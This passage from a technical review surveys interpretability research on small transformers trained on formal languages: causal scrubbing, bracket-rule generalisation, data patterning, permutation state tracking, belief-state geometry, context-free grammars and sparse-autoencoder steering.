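The detailed account does much worse than the constant guess on loss. Redwood's researchers acknowledged this in a comment after publication and said they should have included the comparison. They still considered the explanation meaningful. The model is very confident, so each error that scrubbing causes adds a lot to the loss, and they expected that rescaling the model's outputs would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. The accuracy figures give some support to this reply, since 82% is better than the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". But the comparison with a constant guess also weakens the broad account, because the original version, at 88%, is barely better than the guess and only the 93% version is clearly better.

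The scores have other problems. The original version scored 88% despite being wrong about the count heads, because the count test alone agrees with the corrected version on most random strings. In another case, a more specific hypothesis scored 84%, while the broader one it refined scored 77%. The researchers rejected the improvement as an artefact of drawing more pieces independently, which diluted misleading signals. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial graphs with known answers and found that it can accept false hypotheses when swaps lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others, leaving the average unchanged.

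Causal scrubbing can sometimes distinguish two algorithms that always give the same output. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls* gives the example of quicksort and merge sort. The hypothesis that a model sorts fits both, but a hypothesis that specifies quicksort's intermediate steps would fail on a model that uses merge sort.

A *Causal Scrubbing* co-author later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" means. The co-author also described the method's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the group to abandon that line of research within months.

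### Training data that fit two rules

Few of Redwood's random strings passed the count test but failed the horizon test. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, removed such strings from training altogether. Every training string satisfied both of the following rules or neither:

- *Equal-count* accepts a string with as many opening as closing parentheses, in any order.
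- *Nested* also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones at any point.

The string `))((` separates equal-count from nested. It has two parentheses of each kind, so equal-count accepts it, but its depth falls below zero (−1, −2, −1, 0), so nested rejects it. Li and colleagues kept 1,000 such strings for testing. A model rejects all of them if it follows nested and none if it follows equal-count.

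They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of heads, the random seeds and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but they treated the separating strings very differently:

- 66 models rejected none of the separating strings. Of these, 61 had one layer and five had three.
- 28 models rejected at least 90%. Of these, 15 had two layers and 13 had three. Only three models in the whole population rejected every separating string.
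- 18 one-layer models rejected about 55%, because they accepted any separating string that began with `(`.

The last group is odd because a model that used this first-symbol shortcut on ordinary strings would get many of them wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 models had trained without weight decay, while every one-layer model with weight decay followed equal-count. Weight decay pushed one- and three-layer models towards equal-count, but two-layer models towards nested.

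Li and colleagues conclude that models follow one rule or another rather than a mixture. That fits the one-layer models well, but it fits the deeper ones less well. Only 53% of all the models settled at a rejection rate below 20% or above 80%, and the three-layer models varied widely.

### Predicting the split from attention patterns

Li and colleagues then asked whether attention on ordinary strings predicts which rule a model will apply to separating strings. They looked at attention from the end-of-string symbol, where the model gives its answer. A violation is a position where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones so far. In `))((`, the first three positions are violations and the last is not. They called a head hierarchical if its attention weights separate violations from all other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

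Among the 180 two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the separating strings. Checking for such a head missed 32% of the models that rejected more than half. Many two-layer models favour the nested rule anyway, so the 96% is weaker evidence for the test than it seems.

A better measure is how well a predictor ranks models it hasn't seen. The table shows the probability that the predictor ranks a random nested model above a random non-nested one, where 0.5 is chance. In the last column, the predictor ranks models whose combination of depth and weight decay was absent from the data used to fit it.

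| Predictor | Random split | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Internal analysis predicted the split, but for familiar kinds of model the training settings alone predicted it better. Internal analysis helped most when those settings were new. The hierarchical head also predicted the split slightly worse than generic attention statistics unrelated to nesting, which weakens the case that the prediction depended on understanding the algorithm.

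Li and colleagues also replaced all attention weights with uniform ones, and the effect of this ablation depended on the type of attention head. In models whose heads consistently favoured violations, it lowered the rejection rate on separating strings, as expected if those heads help to apply the nested rule. Other models had "sign-matching" heads, which attend to violations if the last symbol is itself a violation and to the remaining positions otherwise. In these models, ablation raised the rejection rate, so the heads seemed to hinder the nested rule even though they were correlated with it.

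That surprising result depends on labelling the heads by their behaviour on the separating strings. The predictions used labels from ordinary strings, and ablating heads labelled that way tended to lower the rejection rate for both types. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on the separating strings, which may explain part of the difference.

Ablation results on ordinary strings would also have predicted these effects poorly. Ablation reduced accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on separating strings.

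The researchers repeated the prediction test on 79 six-layer models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the structural rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while a model that moves the first auxiliary starts with "Doesn't". The training sentences fitted both rules. The presence of a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary predicted use of the structural rule with a ranking score of 0.76, but ablating such heads changed almost nothing.

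Results from larger language models are mixed. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that features with a distinctive causal role were the most robust predictors of correct answers on unfamiliar inputs. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This task differs from that of Li and colleagues, who compared many models trained on the same data.

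### Choosing training data to select an algorithm

If the same training data can lead to either rule, a slight change to the data might determine which one a model learns. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in *Patterning* with the nested and equal-count rules. They used only strings that both rules classify the same way, rather than the obvious method of adding correctly labelled strings like `))((`, which the rules classify differently. This restriction makes the test closer to a situation where nobody can write examples that separate good behaviour from bad.

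Their method relies on the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a solution. When λ is low, many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. If solutions A and B fit n training examples equally well, Bayesian theory gives approximately

log(probability of A / probability of B) ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ favours the solution with the lower value by about 200,000 to 1. Wang and Murfet assume that ordinary training is similarly biased towards lower λ, which they describe as a hypothesis rather than a theorem. If so, raising λ for the unwanted rule should make training less likely to find it.

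They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 30 of Li and colleagues' models, with two or three layers, four heads per layer and the same weight decay.
2. For each model, they estimated how giving more weight to each of 1,024 training strings would change λ. This quantity is the string's susceptibility. They estimated it by sampling many slightly altered versions of the weights and measuring how the loss on that string varied together with the overall loss.
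3. They averaged the susceptibilities over the three models closest to nested, which rejected about 91% of separating strings, and over the three closest to equal-count, which rejected 11%, 0.1% and 0%. They then subtracted one average from the other.
4. They examined the strings with the largest differences and described two types. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as `(())))`. They raise λ more for nested. "Almost equal" strings have counts that differ by two and spend at least as many steps below depth zero as above it, such as `))()`. They raise λ more for equal-count.
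5. They generated thousands of new strings of each type, put copies of them in place of ordinary invalid strings, and trained 100 new models on each modified dataset.

Models trained on the original data rejected 31.0% of separating strings on average. With the almost-nested strings, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 models learned equal-count. With the almost-equal strings, it rose to 49.7%, which shifted the models towards nested but was far from complete control. The larger change to the data had the weaker effect, which Wang and Murfet attribute to rarity, since only about 500 in 100,000 random strings are almost nested, compared with about 3,700 that are almost equal.

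Wang and Murfet also measured λ directly in 15 of the original three-layer models to see whether the method worked for the expected reason. As predicted, the almost-nested data raised λ for nested models and hardly changed it for equal-count models. The almost-equal data was expected to raise λ for equal-count models, but it lowered λ in all the models, with the largest drop in the nested ones. The almost-equal data therefore made the nested algorithm easier to learn, rather than making the equal-count algorithm harder to learn. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory, which describes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

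Both shifts may also have a simpler explanation. The two types of string have the same difference in counts, so they should be about equally hard for a model that counts. Almost-nested strings break the nesting rule only at the last two positions, where a nested model could easily miss the violation, while almost-equal strings tend to break the rule for many steps. A researcher might have chosen similar strings by hand, without measuring susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet compare their datasets only with the original one, so the experiment doesn't show how much the measurements added.

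The computation required is another obstacle. In a separate experiment on a language model with 3 million parameters, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to speed up or prevent the formation of a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

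## How models store the state of automata, hidden Markov sources and deep grammars

A bracket model has to track a stack. Other formal sources have different hidden states, such as the current state of an automaton, a probability distribution over the states of a hidden Markov source, or a place in a parse tree. Researchers have looked for each of these in the activations of trained models, but they have less often changed the stored value and checked whether the output changes as predicted. Evidence from these interventions is strong for some hidden Markov sources and partial for automata, while the main study of deep grammars relies on probes and attention patterns.

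### Tracking permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to read a sequence of permutations (reorderings of a fixed set of objects) and output the resulting order after each one. This means simulating a finite automaton in which each order is a state and each permutation is an input symbol. Three objects give 6 states, and five give 120. Many other state-tracking problems, including the simulation of any finite automaton, can be converted into the five-object task.

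In their notation, 42315 moves the first object to position 4 and the fourth to position 1, and leaves the others in place, so ABCDE becomes DBCAE. Next, 12534 moves the third object to position 5, the fourth to position 3 and the fifth to position 4, which gives DBAEC. The single permutation 32514 has the same effect as these two together. A third permutation, 21345, then swaps the first two objects, which gives BDAEC.

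The grouping does not change the result. Combining the second and third permutations first gives 21534, and applying that to DBCAE also produces BDAEC. A transformer can therefore combine the permutations in different stretches of the sequence at the same time, instead of working through it from left to right.

Li, Guo and Andreas mostly fine-tuned Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, on sequences of 100 permutations. A model that advanced by one permutation per layer would run out of layers long before the end. They found no evidence of that method, but they did find evidence of two others:

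- *The associative algorithm* combines neighbouring stretches. After one layer, each position holds the combined effect of the last two permutations, after two layers the last four, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 permutations, since 2⁷ = 128.
- *The parity-associative algorithm* starts with a shortcut. Every permutation is a series of swaps, and its parity is odd or even depending on the number of swaps. The parity of the final order depends only on how many odd permutations the sequence contains, which a few early layers can work out for all positions at once. This rules out half the possible orders. The model then finds the remaining information by combining stretches, as in the associative algorithm.

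In the example above, 42315 is one swap and 12534 takes two, so their combination, 32514, must be odd.

Under both algorithms, the intermediate layers at most positions hold the combined effect of a recent stretch of permutations. This effect gives the current order only once the stretch reaches back to the start of the sequence, so a probe for the current order would fail in these layers even though the model is tracking the state correctly.

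### Evidence for the two permutation algorithms

Results from linear probes fit this account. In both types of model, the share of final orders that a probe can read rises roughly exponentially with depth. A probe can read the parity of the final order from early layers in parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in associative models.

Parity-associative and associative models also differ in their attention patterns. In three-object parity-associative models, one head attended significantly more to odd permutations at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative models, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths.

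The causal evidence comes from patching experiments by Li, Guo and Andreas. They ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first permutation, then copied one layer's activations for a prefix of the sequence from the first run into the second. In associative models, the prefix needed to recover the first run's answer grew exponentially with depth, as expected if information about the first permutation moves to later positions in ever larger jumps.

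Parity-associative models behaved differently when the two answers had opposite parity. In the middle layers, copying an initial part of the sequence moved the prediction towards the first run's answer but left it with the wrong parity. This is expected from the algorithm, because the parity has already reached the final position by those layers but the rest of the answer has not.

This specific prediction about an intervention came true. Li, Guo and Andreas still describe these patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for the algorithms. Patching also copies everything in the chosen activations, so it shows where the information is but not that someone could insert a chosen order.

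In three-object parity-associative models, the late-layer activations for the six possible orders of the objects form a triangular prism. One axis, parity, separates odd orders from even ones, and each of the three edges along it joins an odd order to an even one. If the model uses this geometry, moving an activation along the parity axis should change the prediction to the other order on the same edge.

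The algorithm a model learns affects its reliability. Associative models generally stay accurate on longer sequences. Parity-associative models still get parity right at lengths where they have begun to get the full order wrong. But models trained on the same data in a different order can learn different algorithms, much as the bracket models learned different rules from the same strings.

A preliminary training task can determine which algorithm a model learns. Models first trained to predict only parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models that started untrained and first learned to predict sequences of permutations generated by a simple topic model always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on random permutations did not affect which algorithm models learned.

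### Belief states in hidden Markov sources

A *belief state* is the probability distribution over hidden states that the best predictor of a hidden Markov source must track. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers trained only to predict the next symbol store this distribution.

For each symbol x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. If η is the current belief, written as a row vector, the belief after seeing x is

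η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator weighs every way of emitting x, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three states: S₀ emits 0 and moves to S₁, S₁ emits 1 and moves to S_R, and S_R emits either bit with equal probability and moves back to S₀. Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and sees a 1. S₀ could not have emitted it. The probability that the source was in S₁ and emitted a 1 is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, in which case it is now in S_R. The probability that it was in S_R and emitted a 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, in which case it is now in S₀. Dividing each probability by their total, 1/2, gives the second row of the table.

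| Symbols seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but not for the one after it. After 0, 1, the symbol two steps ahead is certain to be 0, while after 1, 0, it has a 1/4 chance of being 0. A model that kept only its next-symbol prediction would lose information that it needs one step later.

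### A fractal in the residual stream

The main experiment used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. An observer who sees only the symbols never becomes certain of the state. If the observer starts by assigning equal probabilities to the three states, seeing A changes those probabilities to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and then seeing B changes them to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

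Any belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the whole triangle to a smaller one, shifted towards one corner. Repeated updates make the set of reachable beliefs a fractal, with small copies of the pattern inside larger ones.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional final residual stream to the correct beliefs. The projected activations reproduced the fractal, which appeared gradually during training. It was still visible on held-out data when they fitted the map on only 20% of the inputs. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the projection collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the shape wasn't just an artifact of the regression.

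Mess3 can't be used to tell whether a model represents beliefs about the hidden state or only next-symbol probabilities, because each can be calculated exactly from the other. Its matrices give the probability of an A as 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first state, and the same relation links B and C to the second and third states. The linear fit is still informative, because the output map computes log-probabilities, not probabilities, linearly from the final vector.

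A second source gives better evidence that models store more than their prediction of the next symbol. It emits two random bits, then their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they match), and repeats. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. Distances between the stored beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

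In this case no single layer contained the full geometry, and the regression recovered it only from the activations of all layers together. An edit at one layer might therefore change only part of the belief. Shai, Marzen and colleagues also say that they did not directly test whether the model uses these representations to perform Bayesian updates.

### Storing several beliefs separately

The number of possible hidden states grows quickly when a source has several parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five small sources, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. At every step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 symbols, whose labels did not reveal the parts.

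For a source with five parts that each have three hidden states, a joint belief over every combination of states varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. Separate beliefs lose no information if the parts start out independent and seeing a symbol never makes beliefs about them correlated.

About 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the trained transformer's activations, and the model stored the five beliefs in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A joint representation of the beliefs needs 135 dimensions to capture 95% of its variance, and the main model had only 120. But models with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain why the beliefs were stored separately.

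Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues then replaced some symbols with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which symbols are random, its beliefs about the five parts become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. The models still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though at higher noise levels the activations later expanded to more dimensions. The paper attributes this to a built-in bias toward representing the parts separately. Alternatively, the models may learn the separate beliefs first because these provide most of the improvement in prediction, and learn the correlations later.

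Orthogonal subspaces should make it possible to change one belief without changing the others. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues tested this in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) with two small random automata that receive each other's outputs as inputs. They proved that an optimal observer can still track the two beliefs separately if the beliefs start out independent. Linear probes recovered both beliefs from the trained transformer with R² of at least 0.992.

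They then took the belief about one automaton from a different input sequence and wrote it into the corresponding subspace. Bayes' rule gives the exact next-symbol distribution for the resulting combination of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the model's unedited predictions and that distribution. Writing in a blend of the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions.

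This is a much stricter test than checking whether an edit moves the output in the right direction, because the target is a full set of probabilities. It also shows that a variable that can be read from a model can also be good for controlling it, unlike depth in some of the bracket models. However, the score covers only the next symbol, and Ehrlich and colleagues report that this kind of steering was not effective for every process they tried.

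Separate storage also depends on the model's input. In another experiment, hiding the outputs of one automaton made the two beliefs inseparable and raised the number of dimensions an optimal observer needs from 8 to about 22. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the transformers' activations also rose, from 16 to 27 on average. An edit aimed at only one belief would be harder to define in such a model.

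### Deep grammars with ambiguous strings

Brackets are easy to parse because each closing bracket shows where a unit ends. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed context-free grammars without such markers. Their main grammars have seven levels. In the hardest, each level below the root has only three symbols, and every rule replaces a symbol with two or three from the next level down. The resulting strings of 1s, 2s and 3s are typically 200 to 300 digits long, and at most 729.

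In one of these grammars, the symbol 8 can become 1 2, while the symbol 9 can become 1 2 1 or 1 1. The digits 1 2 1 1 could therefore be an 8 followed by a 9, or a 9 followed by the start of another symbol. Only later digits can determine which reading is correct, and these sometimes come much later.

The standard solution is dynamic programming, which stores the answers to small problems and combines them into answers to larger ones. Here, each problem is to determine whether a given symbol can generate the digits between two positions. If b can generate the digits from position i to k, c can generate those from k to j, and the grammar has a rule a → b c, then a can generate the digits from i to j.

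Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small on strings from these grammars. The better versions usually completed 50-digit prefixes correctly and closely matched the grammar's probabilities. They also produced too many distinct strings to have memorised a small set.

To find the parse, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes to predict, for each digit, which symbol it came from at each level of the tree. On the hardest grammar, probes on the standard model were 100% accurate at the level just above the digits and 86% accurate at the level just below the root. The same probes on an untrained network scored 71% and 69%, so training adds a lot of information about the parse. Versions of the model that encode relative positions reached about 94% at the level just below the root.

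When a digit completes a unit of the tree, a probe can identify that unit from the activations at that digit or immediately next to it. Once the average effect of distance is subtracted, positions at the end of one unit attend most to the nearest ends of other units. Dynamic programming would use the same positions, since the step that combines b and c at position j requires the result stored at position k.

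### Does the model really use dynamic programming?

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models largely imitate dynamic programming, although they can't identify a specific version because there are exponentially many. Their comparison models complicate this conclusion. One used fixed, uniform attention over windows of various lengths, so it could not direct attention to the ends of units. It still matched the hardest grammar's probabilities better than the standard model did, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0011 compared with 0.0046. Probes also recovered the parse from it at least as accurately as from the standard model.

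The model with relative positions and ordinary attention did best, at 0.0004, so attention that depends on content seems to help. But attention to the ends of units isn't necessary for learning these grammars fairly well, just as attention to the last open bracket isn't necessary for bracket languages. A causal test would change the stored identity of one completed unit and check whether the model continues the string as the grammar requires for the new unit.

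### Recovering from errors in the prefix

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether models could recover from mistakes. They gave each digit of a valid prefix a 15% chance of being replaced by a random one, then asked the model to continue. A continuation counted as correct if it would have completed the original prefix.

Models trained only on valid strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Adding errors to the training strings raised this to 79%, 82% or 60%, depending on the type of error. Corrupting only a tenth of the training strings produced most of this benefit.

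These figures are for low-temperature sampling, which favours the most probable symbols. With ordinary sampling, the models trained on errors usually continued a valid prefix correctly but continued a corrupted prefix with further errors. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a "mode switch". This makes sense because the models learn to predict their training data, in which a string that already contains errors is likely to contain more. Models trained on errors can therefore recover from a corrupted prefix, but whether they do depends on the sampling method.

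### Changing how often something occurs in training

Whether a model learns a state may depend on how often that state occurs in its training data. Researchers usually study this by generating many datasets, counting how often a symbol or state occurs in each, and comparing the counts with the trained models' errors. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can give misleading results.

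In a probabilistic automaton, each transition has a probability. One example begins by choosing between a simple language of strings with one or more a's and a version of PARITY that requires an odd number of b's. Lowering the probability of the PARITY branch reduces the number of PARITY strings, but it also changes the typical string length and the rest of the distribution. If a language model then does badly on PARITY, any of these changes could be responsible, or PARITY could be hard for that kind of model.

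For any automaton, their alternative sampler can produce a dataset in which a chosen symbol, transition or state occurs exactly N times. It first divides the N occurrences among the strings. As it generates each string, it adjusts every choice according to how likely it is to lead to the number assigned to that string.

A one-state automaton might emit a with probability 0.4, emit b with probability 0.4 and stop with probability 0.2. At any point before it stops, the chance that it will produce no more a's is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and the chance that it will produce exactly one more is 2/9. To generate a string with exactly one a, the sampler first gives a the weight 0.4 × 1/3 and b the weight 0.4 × 2/9, which rescale to probabilities of 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. It can't stop until it has emitted the a. After that, it emits b with probability 0.4 and stops with probability 0.6.

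The causal and correlational curves can differ because the correlational method compares different automata at different counts. When Snæbjarnarson and colleagues set the number of times a chosen symbol occurred, the error for that symbol fell as the count increased. The correlational error, measured across 952 random automata with 50 states, instead rose until around 250 occurrences and then fell. It rose at first because the automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn for other reasons.

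The gap also appeared when only the probabilities of one automaton varied and its structure stayed fixed. At some states with low counts, the two estimates of the error differed by about a factor of ten. In the causal curves for the PARITY example, the transformer's error levelled off as the number of examples grew, while the error of an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. More data alone is therefore unlikely to be enough for a transformer of that size to learn this state well.

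Fixing the count at a different value also changes other properties of the strings. In the one-state example, the average length is 2.3 for strings with exactly one *a* and 9 for strings with exactly five. The intervention makes the count independent of the choice of automaton, but the count can still affect learning through the string's length and its other symbols.

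## Sparse autoencoder features in bracket, arithmetic and English-like grammars

In the studies so far, researchers mostly looked for a variable they had named in advance, such as depth or parity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces many candidate features, and researchers work out afterwards what each one tracks. On formal languages, SAEs find features that track recognisable grammatical variables, but changing those features had no visible effect on the output in the main study.

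### How an autoencoder feature can steer a model

An SAE takes a vector x from the residual stream. Its encoder computes a vector z of feature activations, usually longer than x, and its decoder rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most activations to zero, so each input uses few features. Top-k autoencoders drop this penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

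Each feature f has its own column d_f in the decoder matrix, which is a direction in the residual stream. To steer, a researcher clamps the feature: they replace its activation z_f with a chosen value c and run the decoder again. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also add back the part of x that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Everything else then cancels, and the edit is

x′ = x + (c − z_f) d_f.

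If z_f = 1, c = 5 and d_f = (0.6, 0.8), the edit adds (2.4, 3.2). Clamping therefore adds a vector whose size depends on how active the feature already is.

As with linear probes, a feature can track a variable perfectly and still be useless for steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows why with a first-order formula. A small edit changes an output score F by about (c − z_f) d_f · ∇F, where the gradient ∇F measures how sensitive F is to each coordinate of x. The encoder determines how well z_f tracks the variable, but the effect of the edit depends on the decoder direction d_f and the later layers. If d_f · ∇F is close to zero, a small clamp barely changes F.

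### Autoencoders on three grammars

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers with 128-dimensional vectors on three PCFGs. More than 99% of the strings that each model generated were valid. The languages were:

- *Dyck-2*, with two bracket types.
- *Expr*, arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its arguments. Operators take one, two or three arguments.
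- *English*, simple subject–verb–object sentences, with ten words for each of six parts of speech.

A program can check Expr with one counter that tracks how many expressions are still needed. The counter starts at 1, and a symbol that takes n arguments changes it by n − 1. For the sequence of a two-argument operator, the digit 3, a one-argument operator and the digit 7, the counter becomes 2, 1, 1 and then 0, which means the expression is complete.

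The researchers trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 features on the output of the first layer. They varied the sparsity method, its strength and the normalisation. To score each SAE, they replaced the model's activations with its reconstructions and measured the percentage of generated strings that were still valid. The table gives averages over all widths and sparsity strengths.

| Sparsity method | What is normalised | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
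|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | nothing | 0.01 | 33.3 | 0.3 |
| Top-k | nothing | 49.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 |
| Top-k | input | 50.0 | 99.8 | 80.8 |
| Top-k | input and decoder, with a learned offset | 3.5 | 69.1 | 50.1 |
| Top-k | input and reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The other L1 variants all averaged below 7%, so a researcher who picked the wrong normalisation could conclude that the method fails on these languages.

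### Which features appeared

Menon and colleagues searched only autoencoders with high reconstruction accuracy. They inspected features by hand, proposed an explanation for each, and measured how strongly it correlated with the feature's activation.

On Dyck-2, one feature was active at depth 11 or more (correlation 0.92), in data with an average depth of about 8. Two others tracked whether the stack for one bracket type was empty (0.93 and 0.81). Another had related values at an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket. On Expr, a feature was active when exactly one more expression was needed (0.97). The English model had features for adjectives, verbs, adverbs and conjunctions, with correlations from 0.93 to above 0.99.

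Nearly all of these features came from top-k autoencoders. Menon and colleagues say that the L1 penalty consistently failed to produce interpretable features, although their list includes one obtained with that penalty, for the last symbol of an Expr string.

### Clamping the features changed nothing

To test for causal effects, the researchers clamped a feature at every position while the model generated text, using values from −v to v, where v was the largest absolute activation they had observed. Trying both signs matters because testing only one can hide an effect. In a toy-model audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a steering effect that measured exactly zero only because the learned direction pointed the wrong way and the output's ReLU cut off the result.

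For Expr, Menon and colleagues gave the model four unfinished expressions that needed 1, 2, 4 and 8 more expressions. The model produced exactly the required number whether they clamped the "exactly one more" feature to −v, 0 or v. If the model used this feature as a counter, clamping it high should have made the model stop too early. On English, clamping the adjective feature had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences, and clamping the other part-of-speech features gave similar results. They report no clamping result for Dyck-2.

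The Expr result is weaker evidence than it looks. In this grammar, the correct probabilities for the next symbol are the same whether one expression is missing or eight, and change only when the counter reaches zero. A perfect model therefore does not need "exactly one more" for its current prediction, much as the Dyck-(20,10) models did not need depth to choose a closing bracket. The feature could still matter if later positions read it through attention, but the second layer could also compute the count from the operators and digits.

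The English result is more informative, because only a noun may follow an adjective. But the listed part-of-speech features came from autoencoders that kept 128 features active at each position, equal to the number of dimensions in x. Several of these features may encode the part of speech, so clamping one would leave the others in place. This is an inference, and clamping all the adjective features together would test it.

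### A training objective that rewards causal effect

Menon and colleagues then added a third term to the SAE's training loss. Let g(z) be the output scores that the model produces when it continues from the decoded features z. For two positions in the same string with feature vectors z₁ and z₂, and a random mixing weight r between 0 and 1, the new term is the mean squared difference between

g(r z₁ + (1 − r) z₂) and r g(z₁) + (1 − r) g(z₂).

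Blending the features of two positions should blend their predictions in the same proportion. Each position is blended with the one whose feature vector is most similar to its own, which keeps the changes small.

With this term, clamping worked on English for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Raising the adjective features made the model produce more nouns, as expected from the grammar. But grammaticality dropped sharply once the mix of words shifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues connect this to a general trade-off between control and output quality. The test design probably contributed too, since clamping at every position promotes a noun after every word, and this grammar never allows two nouns in a row.

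The new term also favours features that affect the output almost linearly, and the attention step is much less linear than the feedforward step. When the researchers clamped an adjective feature and kept only the resulting change in the feedforward output, they reproduced nearly the whole effect. Keeping only the change in attention output barely altered the predictions. The term favours features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs because what may follow each of these is always the same, whereas what may follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object.

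On Dyck-2 and Expr, the new autoencoders had no interpretable features. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the need for attention in languages that, like these two, require a stack or a counter.

### Each design assumes a geometry

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why autoencoders miss variables that a model represents. An encoder can activate a feature only in regions of a certain shape, so it can isolate a concept only if the concept's activations fill such a region.

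| Design | A feature is active when | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | w · x + b is above zero | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | w · x + b is above a learned threshold | The same |
| Top-k | its score is among the k largest | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | x is close enough to the feature's prototype, compared with other prototypes | Concepts differ in distance |

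SpaDE, their own design, measures the squared distance from x to a learned prototype for each feature, then converts the distances into non-negative activations that sum to one. Features with distant prototypes get activations of exactly zero, so the number of active features can vary between inputs.

Hindupur and colleagues used artificial data to test what happens when a sparse autoencoder's assumptions about its data are wrong. In one test, the points formed clusters in a plane, and no straight line could separate the clusters near the origin from the others. The researchers scored features with F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 on a separable cluster but at most 0.5 on an inseparable one, while SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a top-k autoencoder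 explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

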